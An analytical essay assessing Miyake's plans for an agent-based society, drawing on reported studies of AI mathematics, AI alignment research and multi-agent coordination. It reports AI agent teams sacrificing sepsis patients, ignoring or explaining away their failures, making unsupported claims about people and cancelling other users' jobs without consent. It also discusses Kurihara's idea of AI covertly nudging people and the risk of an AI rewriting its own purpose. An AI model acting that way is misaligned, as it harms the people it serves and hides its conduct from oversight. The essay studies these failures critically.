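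Miyake's account predicts that AI can solve closed problems. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a similar view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test", and adds that only a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. AI may solve closed problems much sooner than even people who follow the field expect.

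The division of labour is harder to fit into Miyake's scheme. Alpöge chose the problem, which he had planned to work on since he was a student. He set the direction by combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and finding the right situation to try them again. Alpöge says Claude then got ahead of him. It proposed dozens of surprising steps, including how many operations called theta lifts the argument should chain together. Nobody had given Claude these smaller questions, so it had to work out which ones were worth asking on the way to the proof.

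In Miyake's diagram of frames, the person sets every frame. Here Alpöge set the large frame and part of the approach, and Claude produced many of the small frames. Miyake's claim that AI does not pose problems holds for the choice of the Riemann hypothesis but not for much of the work on it. He also links intuition to open problems, which looks doubtful because a closed problem turned out to need a great deal of what mathematicians would call intuition.

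The remark about similar problems holds up least well. The same release includes a proof of the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. Rubinstein also used Claude to run the checks on the proof, and used Claude and other AI systems to write a guide to it for human readers. No one had to build separate machines to find a proof, operate a university's servers and explain number theory, though these are different jobs.

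### Choosing problems

Research on AI safety provides a closer test of whether AI can tell which problems matter. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Inventing a method takes more than following instructions, so this is strong evidence against the view that AI only carries out instructions. But the failures were already well characterised, so the agents knew what to fix and could measure whether they had fixed it.

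Kurihara describes a limit on AI similar to Miyake's. He writes that AI cannot produce new ideas from nothing, but that it helps people who create something of value by combining existing knowledge. He also mentions the hope that AI itself will one day make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, so he does not treat this limit as permanent. "From nothing" is a demanding standard, since Alpöge's own part in the Riemann proof began with combining two ideas.

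Miyake may still be right that people are better than AI at posing large problems, but the proof is weak evidence for that. Alpöge had settled on his problem as a student, so Claude never had the chance to choose one. A fairer test would let AI choose its own research questions and wait a few years to see which ones were worth asking.

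## Work, creativity and risk in a society of agents

Miyake's plans for society can go ahead before there is an AI that chooses its own problems, because they only require many agents that each do one job well and a way to connect them to people and to one another. In his May 2026 slides, he calls the result an agent-based society.

One agent for each user would replace the many applications that people now have to master. The larger change would be in how people deal with one another. Miyake shows online communication developing from text chats to online meetings with pictures and voices, and then to simulated bodies in a shared virtual space. His next slide replaces the direct link between people with one that runs from person to AI to AI to person.

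The diagram of this chain shows each person with six or seven agents, which doesn't seem to match the single agent Miyake promised. One of them probably acts as the user's contact and passes jobs to the others, since each of his agents has only one function.

Miyake describes a "mother AI" that creates agents, gives them knowledge, and later extinguishes them and absorbs what they know. While they exist, the agents exchange knowledge with one another and communicate with people. Miyake also expects AI to accumulate an "AI culture", which would change AI as human culture changes society. Some AIs would act as scientists and artists, compiling and promoting this culture.

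### Arranging a meeting

Suppose Emi would like to have lunch with Daichi, a former colleague.

1. Emi tells her agent that she wants to see Daichi next week, preferably on Thursday.
2. The mother AI creates a scheduling agent for each of them and supplies what the job requires, such as how local restaurants take bookings.
3. Emi's scheduler proposes Thursday. Daichi has a hospital appointment that day, which he wouldn't want to mention, so his scheduler replies only that Thursday is impossible and offers Friday.
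4. Emi collects her son from school at three on Fridays. Her scheduler accepts a table at noon and books it.
5. Each of them receives a message with the time and place.
6. The mother AI extinguishes both schedulers and absorbs their knowledge.

Neither of them has spent more than a minute on this. But if Emi had phoned, she might have heard in Daichi's voice that something was wrong. Miyake's networked world contains "human agents" as well as AI agents, so Daichi could presumably answer for himself, though the arrangement is meant to save him from having to.

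The last step is more troubling because the mother AI collected the knowledge of both schedulers, even though Daichi's had been discreet towards Emi's. Miyake's slide doesn't name an operator for the mother AI or set any limit on what it absorbs. An agent that disappears after each job is also hard to get to know, and trust in an artificial other takes time.

### Cities run by AI

Miyake wants to run cities with the three-part model he developed for games. In his University of Tokyo article, he proposes connecting "smart spaces", each run by a spatial AI, until they cover the city. A separate AI for the whole city keeps a digital copy of it in a game engine and uses the copy to predict the near future.

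The spatial AI has more power in a city than in a game, where it mostly answers queries about routes and positions. In the city, according to the article, it also "orders and influences the agents and machines in the space".

The May slides add a chain of command headed by an intelligence for the whole city, which Miyake also calls the city's consciousness. Other AIs manage traffic as a whole, individual areas, buildings, roads, plazas and the flow of people. He labels the links between levels "restraint and delegation", paired with "report". So a higher AI leaves the work to a lower one and restrains it when necessary, as the meta AI in a game tells a companion to stay out of a fight. Other links carry commands, monitoring, control or cooperation.

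Miyake gives protection against natural disasters as an example of what such a city could do. If water rises in an underpass during a typhoon, the spatial AI there recognises the flood, lowers a barrier and orders a cleaning robot out. The road AI sends cars down the next street and reports this. The city AI predicts that the detour will block the way to the hospital, so it restrains the road AI, which has to find another route.

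The diagram shows drones, robots, digital avatars and people together. A robot can take orders, but the slide has no text on whether pedestrians are ever given orders or may refuse them.

Miyake also writes that looking at the digital copy of a place shows what is happening there better than going in person. In a typhoon that is mostly true, since officials can't stand in every underpass. But if a sensor fails, a flooded underpass looks dry to everyone relying on the copy.

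Miyake comes closest to saying whether his system is centralised or distributed in the University of Tokyo article, where he calls his model "autonomous distributed cooperative". That description suits a game companion that finds its own way to a rock, but a single consciousness for a city and a mother AI for all agents are centralised by any ordinary standard. The introduction to the final part of Hitachi's dialogue on Linking Society raises the same question about how AI will develop and announces a discussion of cloud computing and "edge" computing, which processes data near the user, but it doesn't attribute an answer to Miyake.

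He most likely wants both. Another May slide distinguishes an AI that works alone as social infrastructure from one that pairs with a person to provide personal services. The infrastructure AI would handle the flood, and the paired AI would handle the lunch. This separation would be hard to maintain if the mother AI absorbed the personal agents' knowledge.

### Work

Miyake says little about jobs in his slides. One diagram shows a person working for society with support from AI, which leaves the person in the job. Another shows robots and AI supporting an ageing society with too few children. He then repeats that diagram, adding the question of what the relation between people and AI should be, and moves on to another subject.

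The two diagrams are compatible only where workers are scarce. A care home with ten posts and seven applicants can use AI to let seven people do the work of ten without anyone losing a job, but an office with all ten posts filled could use the same AI to dismiss three people. Miyake's picture of AI as support is therefore more convincing for nursing in Japan than for occupations with more applicants than posts, which may well include game development.

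Keio University researcher Satoshi Kurihara writes more bluntly in his article on coexistence that people will have to turn from cogs into motors, or AI may take their place.

### A game and a fifth

For creative work, Miyake proposes that people make 100% of a game and AI add about 20% on top, either to suit the player or in response to the player's prompt. The AI might add a branch to the story, put one more floor in a dungeon or adjust the enemies a little. Players' own machines would generate this material, and players would share and rank it through a server.

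A game might have a dungeon with ten floors, all made by designers. A player could type in Miyake's sample keywords, which describe a cave deep in darkness on a moonlit night, and the AI would build two extra floors to match. The player could upload them for others to download, and the best ones would rise in the ranking. The original ten floors would still be a complete game for anyone who ignored the additions.

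Miyake admits that much of what AI generates will be dull, and suggests that perhaps one piece in a thousand will be a masterpiece. At that rate, 50,000 players who each made a pair of floors would produce 50 masterpieces, which is a lot for any game, but someone would have to find them. If every player tried and rated three other people's floors, each pair would get only three ratings on average, too few to tell a masterpiece from a pair that three people happened to like.

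The game designer Yoko Taro, creator of *Nier*, is much gloomier. Automaton's *Yoko Taro fears game developers will lose their jobs to AI* reports his conversation with three other Japanese designers about the future of adventure games. Yoko thinks that in fifty years people may treat game creators "like bards", as leftovers from an earlier age. He also predicts that AI will generate new story routes to suit each player's taste. Kazutaka Kodaka, creator of *Danganronpa*, objected that such personal games would no longer be a shared experience, so there would probably be no new worldwide hits.

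Miyake's scheme answers Kodaka fairly well. Two friends who have played the same ten floors can compare their two extra floors, and Miyake writes that such differences give people something to communicate about. The scheme answers Yoko less well, because Miyake gives no reason for the figure of 20%, and a studio that found players happy with the AI's floors could save money by having designers make five floors instead of ten.

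In 2020, Kurihara ran a project in which AI generated plot outlines and characters' faces for a new manga, and professional creators chose what to use. His team expected them to pick the coherent plots. Instead, the creators rejected those as boring or obvious and praised outlines that the team had considered nonsense. One of these became the finished story, *Paidon*. Kurihara concludes that skilled creators can connect ideas that seem too far apart to anyone else.

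This is a single project with an early system, but it suggests a job for creators that Yoko's forecast leaves out. It also shows a weakness in Miyake's ranking. Players can judge whether a dungeon floor is fun as it stands, so a strange, half-broken floor would probably rank at the bottom even if a good designer could turn it into something new.

### Risk and control

In Miyake's account of the city, danger mostly comes from outside. The city AI protects residents from disasters and looks after the city's internal state as if it were a body. A few details in the May slides come close to treating the AI itself as a risk. Higher AIs can restrain lower ones, and a diagram of a game that generates its own content includes a person in the process (a "human in the loop"). The question about how people and AI should relate could cover almost anything.

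In the sources examined, Miyake does not address misuse of agents, responsibility for an agent's mistakes or the loss of human control over AI, though he may have views on all of these. The typhoon example shows why such views need stating. If the lowered barrier delays an ambulance, the blame could fall on the company that made the spatial AI, the city that bought it or the official who delegated the decision.

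Kurihara is more explicit about the risks. His earlier article in *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("The True Nature of AI Threat Arguments, and Coexistence between People and AI") covers biased data, lost jobs and autonomous weapons. In the later article on coexistence, he warns that people could lose control completely if an AI rewrote its own purpose, which is the one thing people still set for the autonomous AI he describes. He wants developers to proceed carefully because their first designs will influence how AI evolves even after it starts improving itself.

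Yet Kurihara would hand over more to AI than Miyake proposes. He doubts that humanity can deal with war and global warming unaided, because measures that benefit a society often sacrifice some of its members. He expects people to learn to accept AI's judgment through good experiences, beginning with easy questions. His model is the Buddha in the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, who lets the monkey king fly to what he believes is the end of the world and then reveals that he never left the Buddha's palm. Kurihara's only complaint is that the Buddha revealed himself. He would like AI to watch over people unseen and nudge them occasionally, while they believe they are managing alone.

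This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He wants AI to explain its judgments, and he says that following AI differs from obeying it because people choose to trust it. But people can't ask for the reasons behind a nudge they never noticed. The AI companion Miyake describes is at least visible, and its user can argue with it.

### Agents that share a goal

Miyake's city depends on many AIs, each responsible for its own area, producing a good result together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI teams can do this. It compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same job. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, and all nine agents ran on the same model and had the same goals.

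One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a program that caught exactly 95% of cases with no false alarms would have cost about $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

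Teams of agents sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The drop was about 35 points for two other strong models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But more capable models don't always make worse teams. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points.

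Much of the trouble came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they found that it missed sick patients, they more often ignored the failure, explained it away or treated it as another agent's responsibility. In the sepsis task, these differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker in the news task, where it held consistently for only one model.

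The obvious remedies, such as a group chat or having agents review each other's work, didn't reliably help. The best one was to write down the safety requirements and also make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and writing software is very different from running a city. But their teams had a central manager, as Miyake's city does, and still did worse than a single agent. Putting one AI in charge of the others is therefore not enough. In the typhoon, the road AI might notice that the detour blocks the hospital but carry on, because hospitals are outside its area. An AI, or preferably a person, would need the explicit duty to check the city as a whole and the power to overrule any part of it.

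### One agent for each person

Emi's and Daichi's agents are in a different position, because they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this arrangement in 77 scenarios with five models from three developers. The users had to share a limited resource. The researchers compared two setups, one where each user had a separate agent and one where a single coordinator served everyone, and scored the result for the group.

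| Shared resource | Measure | Separate agents that can talk | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Share of best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Full clinic calendar, facts spread over several calls | Urgent and displaced patients both booked | 70% | 85% |

These figures are for Claude Opus 5. In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked restaurants and trips together, and one user made a particular request, such as only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

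This last setting is closest to the lunch, and the failures have a familiar cause. Agents often checked out before a request reached them. In at least 94% of completed orders and bookings, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed it, but that agent had received it by then in only 47% to 67% of cases. In more than half of the Claude teams' attempts, at least one agent also made an unsupported claim about a person. If Daichi's scheduler told Emi's, without any basis, that he hated Fridays, the two of them might never find out.

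Larger teams also had trouble with the computing budget. When teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba had the opposite problem and often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent. Their teams usually scored higher when they did so.

Most of these failures could be fixed. Preventing an agent from completing an order until it had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts, compared with 46% for simply trying again. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, so separate agents don't necessarily do worse.

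The most encouraging result for Miyake comes from the computing budget. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams, while each user kept a separate agent. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. This arrangement is close to Miyake's game model, in which a meta AI directs characters that still act for themselves.

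The lead could do this because the researchers had told it what to maximise. People who share a city disagree about what to maximise, and some would accept a worse result for the group in exchange for an agent that put their own interests first. A common lead may also be missing when agents meet by chance, as the study points out. If Emi's agent came from one company and Daichi's from another, the mother AI could take that role only if both companies let it, and it would then have access to information about the hospital and the school run.
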